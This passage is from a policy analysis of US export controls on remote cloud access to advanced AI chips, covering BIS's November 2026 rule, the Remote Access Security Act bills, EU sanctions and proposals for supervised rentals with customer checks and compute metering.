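The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips exported to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with buyers who could not get them legally. This requirement has no TPP threshold and does not depend on who the data centre's customers are, so a Thai hospital group buying servers to read its own X-rays could need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

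Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that someone reports the shipments, which Stan says happens monthly. So an American cloud company can fill a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption covers only this requirement, so the American company would still need a licence under section 744.24 to supply the Johor site with chips for Chinese customers above the threshold.

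These sales controls may matter more in practice than the rental control, because a licence application lets BIS ask who owns the data centre and who will use it before anything is shipped. After delivery, BIS relies on operators or other sources to learn of changes. Under the rule, governments that "tolerate evasion" therefore also risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system, and the companies involved risk being added to the Entity List.

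Konstantin Pilz, founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Fortune that smuggling networks would probably have to respond by shifting to Japan, Taiwan and Europe (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

The rule also requires companies that make and package chips for others to presume that certain advanced chips belong under 3A090 unless they can show otherwise. It removes some of the ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a place that faces a licence requirement. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chip made abroad, which would otherwise be an obvious alternative to renting an American one.

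### Data centres in the United States

The largest legal route that the rule leaves open is renting chips in America. Although section 744.24 refers to data centres "wherever located", its licence requirement applies to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and delivering a chip to Virginia is none of these. (The EAR recognise in-country transfers only within foreign countries.) A Chinese company can therefore rent 100,000 chips in Virginia without anybody making a transaction that section 744.24 covers.

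About 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report cited by Rogelberg. The report attributes most of this to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. It estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips (range 10,000 to 200,000) from American cloud providers. Even 10,000 B200s would be 30 times the threshold that applies abroad, and 60,000 would be 180 times the threshold.

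Those figures are estimates with a twentyfold range, and they do not measure how much of the computing power goes to Chinese AI development. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, which needs computers in the United States to serve its users, and some of the rented chips may be used for that.

Washington has some reasons to prefer this route. American providers must obey American courts and are easier to collect intelligence from, and the limits on US persons apply to everyone working in their data centres. But the rule does not add a requirement to find out what customers there are computing. If BIS enforces the rule strictly abroad, more Chinese customers may accept American surveillance in exchange for access.

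Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and that remote access had been "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. Nvidia profits from rentals, so he has an interest in describing it that way. But his description matches what BIS told cloud providers from 2009 onwards, and it still matches the law for data centres in the United States.

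### Small rentals, other chips and other machines

Outside the United States, a restricted customer can still rent up to 12 million TPP from a data centre without triggering section 744.24. Physics simulation needs fewer chips than frontier AI, so the threshold restricts it less. The engineering firm's order of 80 H100s comes to about 1.3 million TPP, roughly a tenth of the limit, but would still have qualified for the TOP500 list. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s, the most that fit under the limit, would reach about 36 petaflops, 12 times the speed of the slowest system on the list.

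A customer might also rent just under the limit from several unrelated operators. The limit applies to the total computing power within a data centre or a set of linked ones, and data centres run by two competitors in Osaka and Frankfurt would not normally be linked. A large training run or simulation slows down when its parts exchange data over long distances, but splitting has little effect on work that divides into independent jobs, such as testing thousands of variants of a design. BIS could perhaps argue that a customer who connects the sites with its own software has linked them, and the law would be clearer if BIS addressed the point.

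The rule is also unclear about the reverse case, in which one data centre serves several customers. BIS's explanation refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". A data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies if the threshold applies to each customer separately, but to only one of them if it applies to all D:5 customers together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how computing power is added up as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

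The rule does not cover chips made without American technology, because the EAR do not apply to them. This excludes fewer chips than it might seem, because the November rule keeps a provision that extends the EAR worldwide to advanced chips that are the direct product of certain American technology, and American software and equipment are common throughout chip design and manufacturing. BIS warned in May 2025 that even Huawei's Ascend chips, which are designed and made in China, were probably produced in violation of US export controls. Switching a data centre from Nvidia to Ascend chips may therefore replace one legal risk with another.

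Supercomputers built only from ordinary processors contain no covered items, so they fall outside section 744.24 however fast they are. Japan's Fugaku, for example, has more than 150,000 processors, each far too slow to meet the definition in 3A090. Applying the TPP formula to the whole machine's measured speed of 442 petaflops on 64-bit numbers gives about 28 million, more than twice the threshold. Yet a company in Japan would not need a licence under the new rule to rent an identical machine to a Chinese customer. The older entry for high-performance computers, 4A003, could restrict shipping such a machine, but it does not control remote use.

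Quantum computers are outside the rule for the same reason. They have their own entry, 4A906, which section 744.24 does not cover. BIS could add entries to the section later, but it would have to write a different threshold for quantum computers because TPP is a meaningless measure for them.

The rule also removes a control that could have limited what customers gain from renting. When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it deleted entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed AI models but was never enforced. Section 744.24 controls access to the machines during training, but no comparable entry now covers the finished model that a customer keeps.

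### The dispute over earlier rentals

Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers before November 2026 want to know whether they broke the law. The dispute Morrison Foerster raises seems to be about what it means to supply a chip "for" somebody.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2023 headquarters rule covers advanced chips "for an entity that is headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau. On a broad reading, a chip that a Malaysian operator buys to rent to a Chinese company is "for" the Chinese company. Many rentals since November 2023 would then have involved illegal sales or transfers. On a narrower reading, the chip is "for" only the company that physically receives it. BIS's example in the regulation supports the narrower reading, since it describes a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data server provider operating in another country, which would possess the chips.

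Operators can also cite the three advisory opinions and the May 2026 guidance in which the Bureau of Industry and Security let genuine data centre operators keep using their chips. The guidance offers limited protection because it applies only "until further notice" and covers only operators "engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". Whether the operators' activities are consistent with the EAR is the question in dispute.

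The wording of the November rule partly supports each side. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", but it also says that it is "establishing new restrictions" and "adding" an end-use control. If rentals to Chinese companies had already required a licence, there would have been less need for a new section. Under the provision for existing suppliers, those without a licence after 90 days "face future export restrictions", a phrase that does not mention penalties for what they did before. The narrower reading of the 2023 rule therefore seems stronger for ordinary rentals. It would not protect an operator that acted as a front for a Chinese buyer, or one that knew of a weapons use.

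BIS says that the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems. A data centre that already provides 20 million TPP to a Chinese social media company, all of it for recommending videos, should therefore be able to continue without a licence. Morrison Foerster nevertheless treats the interaction between this exemption and the 90-day deadline as needing discussion. An operator with a mixture of exempt and other work has a harder problem, because it must decide which chips to count.

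### Responses since publication

Congressional supporters welcomed the rule at once. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closed "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years". Ten months earlier, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

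Commerce then added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers.

The market seems to have reacted before BIS could decide many licence applications. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The figure includes both cancelled contracts and postponed ones, some of which may go ahead with a licence. It also covers weeks when a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed was in the news. In SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that suppliers and investors are "putting the brakes on anything related to China". Some of them might have done so without a new rule.

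SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese AI companies may train models at home and run them for users on machines overseas. The threshold covers both training and running models, but running them is easier to split into small, separate rentals. If the prediction is right, section 744.24 will push Chinese companies towards renting machines to run models, which it controls less well than renting them for training.

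Rhodium Group modelled how different policies would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. If the United States robustly enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and also withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China, the ratio in 2027 rises from 6 to 12. By 2030 it is between 5 and 17, depending mainly on how many chips China can make itself. In the other scenario, President Trump makes a deal that channels Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies, and the ratio falls to 3 or 5 by 2030.

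The first scenario combines three policies, so the doubling cannot be credited to the rental rule alone. Both scenarios are compatible with the current rule. Case-by-case review lets BIS refuse nearly everyone or approve selected providers, and the exemption for American companies in the five countries would already help steer business towards them. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome lies between the two scenarios.

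### Banning or exempting the service itself

The European Union took a more direct approach to Russia. Its nineteenth sanctions package, adopted in October 2025, bans providers from supplying high-performance computing and quantum computing services to the Russian government or entities established in Russia. Because the ban applies to the service, a German company must refuse a Russian customer whether the machine uses Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or qubits. It does not have to work out whether the chips contain American technology or calculate their total TPP.

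The EU rule covers three of the gaps in the American rule: machines on the regulator's own soil, supercomputers without AI chips, and quantum computers. But EU sanctions bind only people and companies in the EU, EU nationals and companies abroad, and business done at least partly in the EU. A Malaysian operator with no European connection can ignore them, whereas American export controls still apply to the chips it has installed. The EU test also depends on where the customer is established, while the American test extends to the customer's ultimate parent. A Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai would not count as established in Russia, although serving it could still be illegal if the computing power was really for the parent.

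A service ban also suits sanctions against a country the EU has already cut much of its trade with. The United States has so far wanted to keep some commercial computing business with China, as the exemption for recommender systems shows. It would need many more exceptions if it copied the EU's wording.

China has proposed export controls that treat services much as BIS used to. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese company could need a licence to install its model on a server in Singapore, but would not need one to let a customer in Singapore use it on a server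 in Shanghai.

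## The case for treating remote access as an export

The November 2026 rule controls where chips go. Most members of Congress who have voted on the question want BIS to control who uses them as well. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, gave the reason in a January 2026 debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

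The case for treating remote access as an export depends on the purpose of chip controls. BIS restricted advanced chips in 2022 because of the calculations they make possible, and a rented chip does the same calculations as one the customer owns. A Chinese developer that trains a model on 1,000 H100s in Malaysia can download the same weights it would have got from 1,000 in Shenzhen. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complains in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that barred users get the performance of controlled chips "even though companies are abiding by export rules".

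A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, but this only prevents future calculations. The customer keeps any trained model or simulation results it has already downloaded. Some weapons need a chip on board, but the chips used for cloud computing are mostly kept in data centres, whoever owns them.

Customers also switch between renting and buying. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) expect Chinese demand for rented chips to fall if more H200s go on sale in China, and some companies to turn to buying or smuggling if renting becomes harder. That supports the view of Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who wrote the House bill, that export controls "are only as strong as the weakest link". It also means that closing the rental route would put more pressure on the controls against buying and smuggling.

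### Commercial rivalry and bargaining power

Many supporters worry about competition from Chinese AI companies as well as Chinese weapons. Huizenga told the House that the loophole gave the Chinese Communist Party and others "a competitive advantage over American companies". Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who co-sponsors the Senate bill, linked it to "global economic competitiveness" in the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the CCP said it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

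This argument would justify much wider controls than the argument about weapons. A Chinese model that recommends products to online shoppers is no military threat, but it helps a Chinese company compete. BIS exempted such models in November, so it evidently did not accept the argument in full.

Controlling remote access also protects U.S. bargaining power, because the United States can trade access to chips for something else only if China cannot get the same computing power without U.S. permission. Until November, a Chinese company that disliked BIS's conditions on H200 sales in China could rent the same chips in Malaysia without those conditions. Nobody in the House debate made exactly this argument, though Huizenga praised the bill for giving "all administrations" the flexibility to restrict access.

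Tang and Tran see this leverage as limited because each new condition gives China another reason to rely on its own chips. Tighter controls may therefore shorten the period in which China needs American ones.

### What the bill would do

The main proposal is Lawler's bill, H.R. 2683, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's powers, which lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would add remote access as a fourth activity that BIS can license and penalise. Logging in to a server would still not count as an export, but BIS could treat it like one.

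If the bill became law, no rental would need a licence until BIS wrote a regulation saying which machines, customers and amounts of computing power were covered. Neither version of the bill sets a threshold like the 12 million TPP in the November rule. The advocacy group FDD Action overstates the bill's effect when it writes in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that adversaries "can no longer reach controlled American technology" as a result. On the same page, the group asks for a ban on such access, know-your-customer checks by cloud providers and clear enforcement powers. The bill would provide the enforcement powers and leave the ban and the checks to BIS.

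The Senate version, S. 3519, is U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it with Wyden and two other senators in December 2025. It has the same name and basic design but defines remote access much more narrowly.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Which items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under the 2018 act | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
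| Which users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies whose ultimate parent is there |
| Which services | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | IaaS only |
| What state of mind | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent access | Not mentioned in the definition |
| What risk finding | The Secretary of Commerce determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" | The Secretary determines that the use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |

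A predecessor to Lawler's bill, which Congress considered before the 2024 election, covered only items on the Commerce Control List, and only if their use might pose a serious risk. Lawler's bill dropped both limits when he introduced it in April 2025. That draft also covered "any other form of access specified in regulations", according to Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, which reproduces it. Before passing the bill, the House deleted that phrase and added the risk finding and the words about state of mind, but it did not restore the limit to listed items.

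At least one member described the wrong version of the bill to the House. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and co-sponsor, said it defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That is the Senate's definition, while the text before the House covered all foreigners.

### How much the wording matters

The Senate text's definition applies only when the user logs in from outside the United States. A Chinese company's engineers could therefore use servers in Virginia from an office in California without being covered. The House text could cover them, because it requires only that a foreign person be in a different place from the machine. The Senate text, however, covers anyone "located" in a listed country, which would include the Shanghai branch of a German carmaker.

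The negligence standard in the House text could change how cloud companies treat their resellers. Under a knowledge standard, an operator whose reseller never names its customers has a defence. Under a negligence standard, BIS could ask whether a careful operator would have checked. Tang and Tran expect that the bill would in practice require something like know-your-customer checks. However, the text describes access "by a foreign person", so it is unclear whether the standard applies to the customer's negligence or the provider's. The House text keeps the existing standard for criminal cases, so negligence could matter only for civil penalties.

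Of the two risk findings, "could pose" lets BIS act before a danger appears, while "has demonstrated" seems to require evidence of harm or at least of a dangerous use. If "the item" means a type of chip, one well-documented case might be enough for BIS to control every rental of that type. If it means a particular machine, BIS would usually act too late.

This difference affects the machines that the November rule left out. Powerful CPU supercomputers and quantum computers are both on the Commerce Control List, so either version could in principle cover remote use of them. For CPU supercomputers, BIS could point to the Chinese machines that it linked in 2015 to nuclear explosive work. It would find it harder to point to a demonstrated risk from quantum computers, since their best-known danger, code-breaking, is still in the future.

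The Senate text's examples of serious risks are AI models that help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control; offensive hacking tools; and abusive surveillance. Simulating a warhead on a rented supercomputer is not among them, but the list begins with "such as", so BIS could still include it. The examples also omit commercial rivalry, although several sponsors give it as a reason for the bill.

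### Training a model on a managed platform

IAPS wants the bill to pass but thinks the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow. The Senate text takes its definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) from the standards institute NIST, which classifies managed platforms separately as platform as a service (PaaS).

A Chinese company might want to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia for three weeks to train a language model. The November rule does not apply, because the chips are in the United States. If the company rents the servers as IaaS, its engineers log in, install their own software, run the training and then download the weights. Under the Senate text, BIS could require a licence for this if the Secretary had made the risk finding.

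The company could use a managed training platform instead. An engineer uploads the training program and data and enters the number of chips she wants. The platform chooses the servers, starts the job, replaces any server that fails and saves the weights. She never logs in to a server or chooses an operating system. The job uses the same chips for the same three weeks and produces the same model, but the service is now PaaS, which the Senate text may not cover.

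BIS could argue that the company is in effect renting out processors. Providers would have an incentive to design services that weaken this argument, and large customers would have an incentive to use them. The gap is also odd, because the provider of a managed platform normally knows more about the job than a company that rents out bare machines.

IAPS therefore proposes adding PaaS to the definition, along with any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. Because the proposal includes NIST's whole PaaS category, it would also cover managed platforms for running physics simulations. It would not cover a finished airflow simulation program that runs in a browser, because that is SaaS.

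### Why SaaS could bring in AI models

The House text has no such gap, since it covers any network connection. In *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the text as covering SaaS. Most AI models are sold as SaaS. When someone in Shanghai types a question into an American chatbot, controlled chips in a data centre run the model and send back the answer, so that person is using both the chips and the model remotely. A law that lets BIS regulate remote access through SaaS would therefore let it decide which foreigners may use American AI models, even if they never receive a copy of the weights.

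BIS has already come close to treating remote access as an export without the bill. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. According to IAPS, the letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users and defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country "in any manner". It is unclear whether that includes answering a foreigner's question from a server in the United States. Anthropic seems to have assumed that it does, because it temporarily shut off all access to the models.

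IAPS suggests that an explicit law could define what BIS may and may not control, so that the government would have less reason to stretch rules written for other purposes. It does not conclude that Congress should leave SaaS out. The suggestion is sensible, but the House text would grant the power without mentioning AI models or setting any limits specific to them.

### Why a statute after the November rule

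Before November, the sponsors' main legal argument was that BIS could not act. McCormick said that it had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners trained models remotely on American chips. IAPS wrote more carefully that BIS did not interpret its powers to include cloud services, citing the three advisory opinions. The November rule shows that BIS could do a good deal under existing law, as long as it tied the control to a chip that someone ships or puts to a new use.

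That method has a limit, which Tang and Tran described nine months before the rule. Members of their working group thought restrictions on overseas data centres were "quite doable", because BIS can attach conditions to chip exports. They thought data centres in the United States would be harder to restrict, because there is no export to attach conditions to. BIS said the rule was about "data centers in third countries". Either version of the bill would let BIS control access from abroad to computers in the United States, which is probably the best remaining reason to pass one.

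A statute would also give the overseas controls a stronger legal basis. An operator that BIS penalised under the November rule could argue that serving a new tenant is not a transfer. If Congress explicitly authorised BIS to regulate remote access, that argument would be much weaker for future rentals.

Both versions of the bill would allow BIS to control remote access, but neither would require it to, so a president who preferred to let Chinese companies rent chips could leave the power unused. Under the Senate version, the power would also expire after ten years. In the House debate, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, complained that President Trump had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, and wrongly said the bill "demands that the administration act".

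H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 went to the Senate Banking Committee, and neither appears to have moved since. wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists referral to the committee as the latest action on the Senate bill. Both bills will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Elizabeth Warren will probably chair the committee, according to PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026). The change of majority will not necessarily hurt the Senate bill, which has two sponsors from each party.

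Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in June 2026. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said that adversaries should not dodge export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy", as the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill could help BIS find suspicious customers, but it would not give BIS the power to stop them.

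### Is the power too broad?

Critics can object that the House text excludes very little. A Brazilian architect who uses American design software on a server in Ohio is a foreign person reaching an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection. BIS could regulate her work if the Secretary determined that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Nobody expects BIS to do so, but the Secretary would only have to inform Congress of planned regulations, not get its approval. IAPS, which supports the bill, warns that an overly broad law would give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". Wise and two colleagues at Crowell & Moring add that cloud companies have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that computing power is not an export.

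The sponsors reply that the power would match one the government already has. McCormick's office says that if the United States can prohibit the export of a technology, remote access to it "should also be subject to control". BIS can already regulate the export of almost any American product, but it allows most of them to be exported without a licence. Both texts would allow BIS to restrict remote access without banning it outright, and they require a finding of serious risk before access counts as remote access. The Senate text would also require the Commerce Department to report within a year on how to protect privacy and reduce compliance costs.

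This is a fair answer to the claim that the bill would shut foreigners out of American software, but a weaker defence of the House text as written. The case for the bill is that people should not be able to rent what they cannot buy, and the Brazilian architect can buy the server. That principle supports roughly the Senate's approach of controlling listed machines and restricted users, but with PaaS added so that customers cannot avoid the controls by choosing a different kind of service.

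There is one good reason to extend the new power beyond the Commerce Control List. End-use controls already apply to unlisted goods, such as an office computer meant for nuclear weapons design, but a power limited to the list would not cover remote use of the same computer. Congress could cover that case by including unlisted items only when the provider knows of a weapons use, but neither text does this.

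## The case for allowing cloud access under supervision

Some supporters of chip controls would let Chinese companies keep renting chips through the cloud, because a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one. BIS asked for comments on cloud computing in October 2023, and *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) recommended supervising rentals instead of banning them.

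When a company sells a chip, BIS can control which country it goes to and who buys it first. After that, the buyer can resell the chip, use it for anything, or combine it with others. Heim and Egan write that a few powerful chips would add little to what China already has, but that a military programme could collect them into a large cluster. BIS therefore has to treat each chip as if it might end up in one. A rented chip stays with the provider, which can check the customer's identity throughout the contract, measure how much computing the customer does and cut off access.

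Heim and Egan also say that a provider can control, in a fairly limited sense, what a rented chip is used for. The provider sees how much computing a customer does, which indicates how large an AI project is, but not what the model is for.

They opposed a general ban because the government could impose one quickly if it became necessary. They expected American companies to reach each new generation of AI models first. An October 2023 executive order required those companies to report safety test results to the government, so officials would learn of a dangerous capability early and could then restrict Chinese customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even with such reports, the plan works only if officials act before a Chinese customer trains and downloads a similar model.

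Tan argues for waiting for a different reason. The United States can use a cut-off as leverage "only once", because it would push Chinese companies towards domestic chips and make later threats less effective. Heim and Egan treat access as something the government can adjust repeatedly. Tan's view seems more realistic for a complete ban, and theirs for limits on particular customers.

### Two designs from 2023

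Two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already examined how BIS might restrict rentals. They published their analysis in two parts, each addressing a different goal. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* came first, in May 2023.

| | Control access to listed chips | Control military, security and intelligence use |
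|---|---|---|
| Barred customers | Any user located in China | Chinese military, security and intelligence bodies, and anyone working for them |
| Machines covered | Advanced AI chips and computers (3A090 and 4A090) | Any machine that a US provider rents out |
| What the provider must know | Where the user is and which chips it is using | Who the customer is or what the work is for |
| Legal basis in 2023 | BIS "arguably" had the power but had not used it | Congress had given BIS clear power in December 2022, most of it unused |

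The main advantage of controlling listed chips is that the provider does not have to judge anyone's purpose. CSET assumed that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, made any Chinese user of advanced chips a risk. But a test based on location misses a Chinese company whose engineers log in from Singapore. Customers could also get similar total performance by renting more chips that are slower and unlisted.

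The design based on users does not restrict ordinary Chinese businesses, but it covers a military laboratory using any hardware, including a supercomputer without AI chips. That makes it the more useful of the two designs against weapons simulation. However, someone has to identify the laboratory, and CSET concluded that it was "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese organisation was purely commercial.

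Both designs had the same legal problem. CSET thought BIS could control cloud services only through the limits on US persons. An Alibaba data centre in Virginia counts as a US person because it is in the United States. A French company's data centre in Indonesia does not, so the limits would apply there only if an American employee was involved in the sale and knew enough about the customer. The French company could avoid the limits by taking Americans off its China sales team. American providers could not, although their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries are not US persons either.

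The November 2026 rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips in the data centre, regardless of who sells the service. CSET had not considered this approach in 2023. This approach would not help with CPU supercomputers, which only the user-based design covers.

Providers also had no duty to find out who or where their customers were. If BIS had adopted either design on its own, it could have punished a provider only by proving afterwards that the provider knew. CSET said the controls would probably be ineffective without customer checks and advised against restricting all customers in China.

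CSET (2024) repeated that advice to BIS. It argued that the headquarters rule of 2023 had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese-owned data centres abroad, and that few Chinese organisations were likely to be renting from American providers. It expected more to do so if the chips available in China fell further behind. By 2026, according to IAPS, reported rentals could increase China's computing power by at least 60 per cent, so one of the main reasons for CSET's advice no longer holds.

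CSET's 2024 submission also changed the user-based design so that the restriction would cover organisations on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. A provider can check a name against a list much more easily than it can investigate a customer's purpose, but a newly created front company will not be on either list.

### How supervised renting would work

Heim and Egan's scheme resembles banks' checks on their customers but would apply only to very large users of advanced AI chips. They set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2023 executive order. No existing model had needed that much computing to train, but Heim and Egan expected the next generation to exceed the threshold.

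A provider can estimate a customer's total from its billing records:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Heim and Egan assume that a training run achieves 40 per cent of it. At that rate, reaching the threshold in 60 days takes at least 48,000 chips, which they estimate would cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour.

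Suppose a Chinese company rents 60,000 H100s from an American provider.

1. **Customer checks.** The provider verifies the company's identity, its key staff and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. Heim and Egan require this only at the threshold, but an order of this size would involve negotiations, so the provider could do it before the job starts.

2. **Metering.** The provider counts chip-hours as they accumulate. Warnings go off at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, after about 24 and 39 days.

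3. **Reporting.** The customer crosses the threshold after about 49 days, and the provider reports it to the Commerce Department. BIS can then decide whether to intervene.

4. **Suspension.** If the company has not passed the checks by this point, the provider ends its access. A company on the Entity List could not rent this much at all.

The 49-day estimate depends on the assumption that the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, because billing records show how long the customer had the chips but not how heavily it used them. If the provider assumed full speed, it would estimate that the customer crossed the threshold after about 20 days. The total may also come from several smaller models, none of which would cross the threshold alone.

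Heim and Egan suggest that providers use network traffic to tell training from other work. Training keeps the links between chips busy in a similar pattern across the whole cluster, and little data leaves the building. A finished model that serves the public sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, with less traffic at night. The provider can observe these patterns without reading the customer's code or data.

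Providers would include smaller rentals in general statistics, telling the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power each region was renting. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals might mean that developers were splitting up large jobs to avoid reports, or sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training.

Providers would compare their lists of customers near the threshold to catch any customer that splits a job among several providers. Heim and Egan propose doing this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names on both lists without revealing the others.

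The 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations would miss most of the rentals discussed so far. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's V3 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, or 4 per cent of the threshold, so it would not have triggered even the first warning. A customer with 757 H100s, the most that fit under the limit in the November rule, would need more than ten years to reach the threshold. The engineering firm's two weeks on 80 H100s would use less than 0.05 per cent of that number of operations.

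Heim and Egan wanted the Commerce Department to update the threshold as AI developed, and a lower threshold would cover models like V3. But no threshold based on the amount of computing is much use against weapons simulation, because that amount does not indicate how dangerous the work is. Heim and Egan's scheme would also let a company on the Entity List keep renting below the threshold, while CSET's user-based design would not.

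CSET had doubts about judging models at all, because a developer may train a model several times and its dangerous abilities may appear only in the last version or after release. It suggested that BIS could instead base its decisions on who the customer was, and could begin by requiring only notifications, which would give it time to adjust the threshold. When the Commerce Department proposed customer checks in January 2024, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported them on CSET's behalf in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, but wanted to delay monitoring AI models until allies had similar rules.

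Heim and Egan warned that if allies did not join the scheme, customers would move to less regulated countries and American providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. They thought the United States could press other countries to join by threatening to withhold chips. BIS could now apply similar pressure by requiring customer checks, usage reports and suspension on request as conditions of a licence under the November rule. These conditions would not cover data centres in the United States, where a scheme for American providers would be easiest to enforce.

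### The same checks for opposite purposes

The idea of renting China computing power instead of selling it chips returned in August 2025, after President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. An essay from CNAS (2025) argued for renting through the cloud, so that China would still pay for American technology but the United States would "permanently maintain its AI chip edge".

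Less than a year later, Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at CNAS, called for an end to Chinese access in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She also wanted cloud providers to verify their customers and report them to the government. Her example was Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Nie responded to the objection that reporting amounts to surveillance by saying that the government would learn who the customers were, not what they were doing.

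People who want to supervise Chinese customers and people who want to exclude them can therefore agree on customer checks. If the government is undecided, it could introduce the checks first and use the reports to decide how much access to allow. Neither Heim nor Egan seems to have said publicly whether the November rule changes their view.

### What US agencies could learn

Supervised access might also help the United States follow China's progress in AI. CSET warned in 2024 that a ban would cut off useful information. If providers reported how much computing power their Chinese customers used, officials could estimate how fast Chinese research was advancing and how widely Chinese businesses were adopting AI. American intelligence agencies could learn more by using their surveillance powers over US cloud providers.

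Chinese companies know about those powers, which is probably why many of them prefer data centres in other countries. CSET expected organisations doing military or intelligence work to be especially wary of foreign providers. The customers the United States can watch are therefore mostly the ones it worries about least, and it may learn a fair amount from cloud rentals about commercial AI companies but very little about missile laboratories.

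Still, some customers rent despite knowing they may be monitored. ByteDance rents heavily in the United States, by the estimates described earlier. It can encrypt its data, but the provider still has to bill it for the chips. Reports on how much customers rent would therefore remain useful even if every customer knew about them, whereas monitoring content reveals less as customers grow more careful. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question and thinks Congress should look into it before closing off access.

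### What providers would have to know

Supervision works only if providers can tell who their customers are and what they use the machines for. Heim and Egan admit that customers' statements about their purpose are hard to verify, and that some services make it technically impossible for the provider to inspect a job. Shell companies can hide the real customer, so Heim and Egan want providers to ask about beneficial owners.

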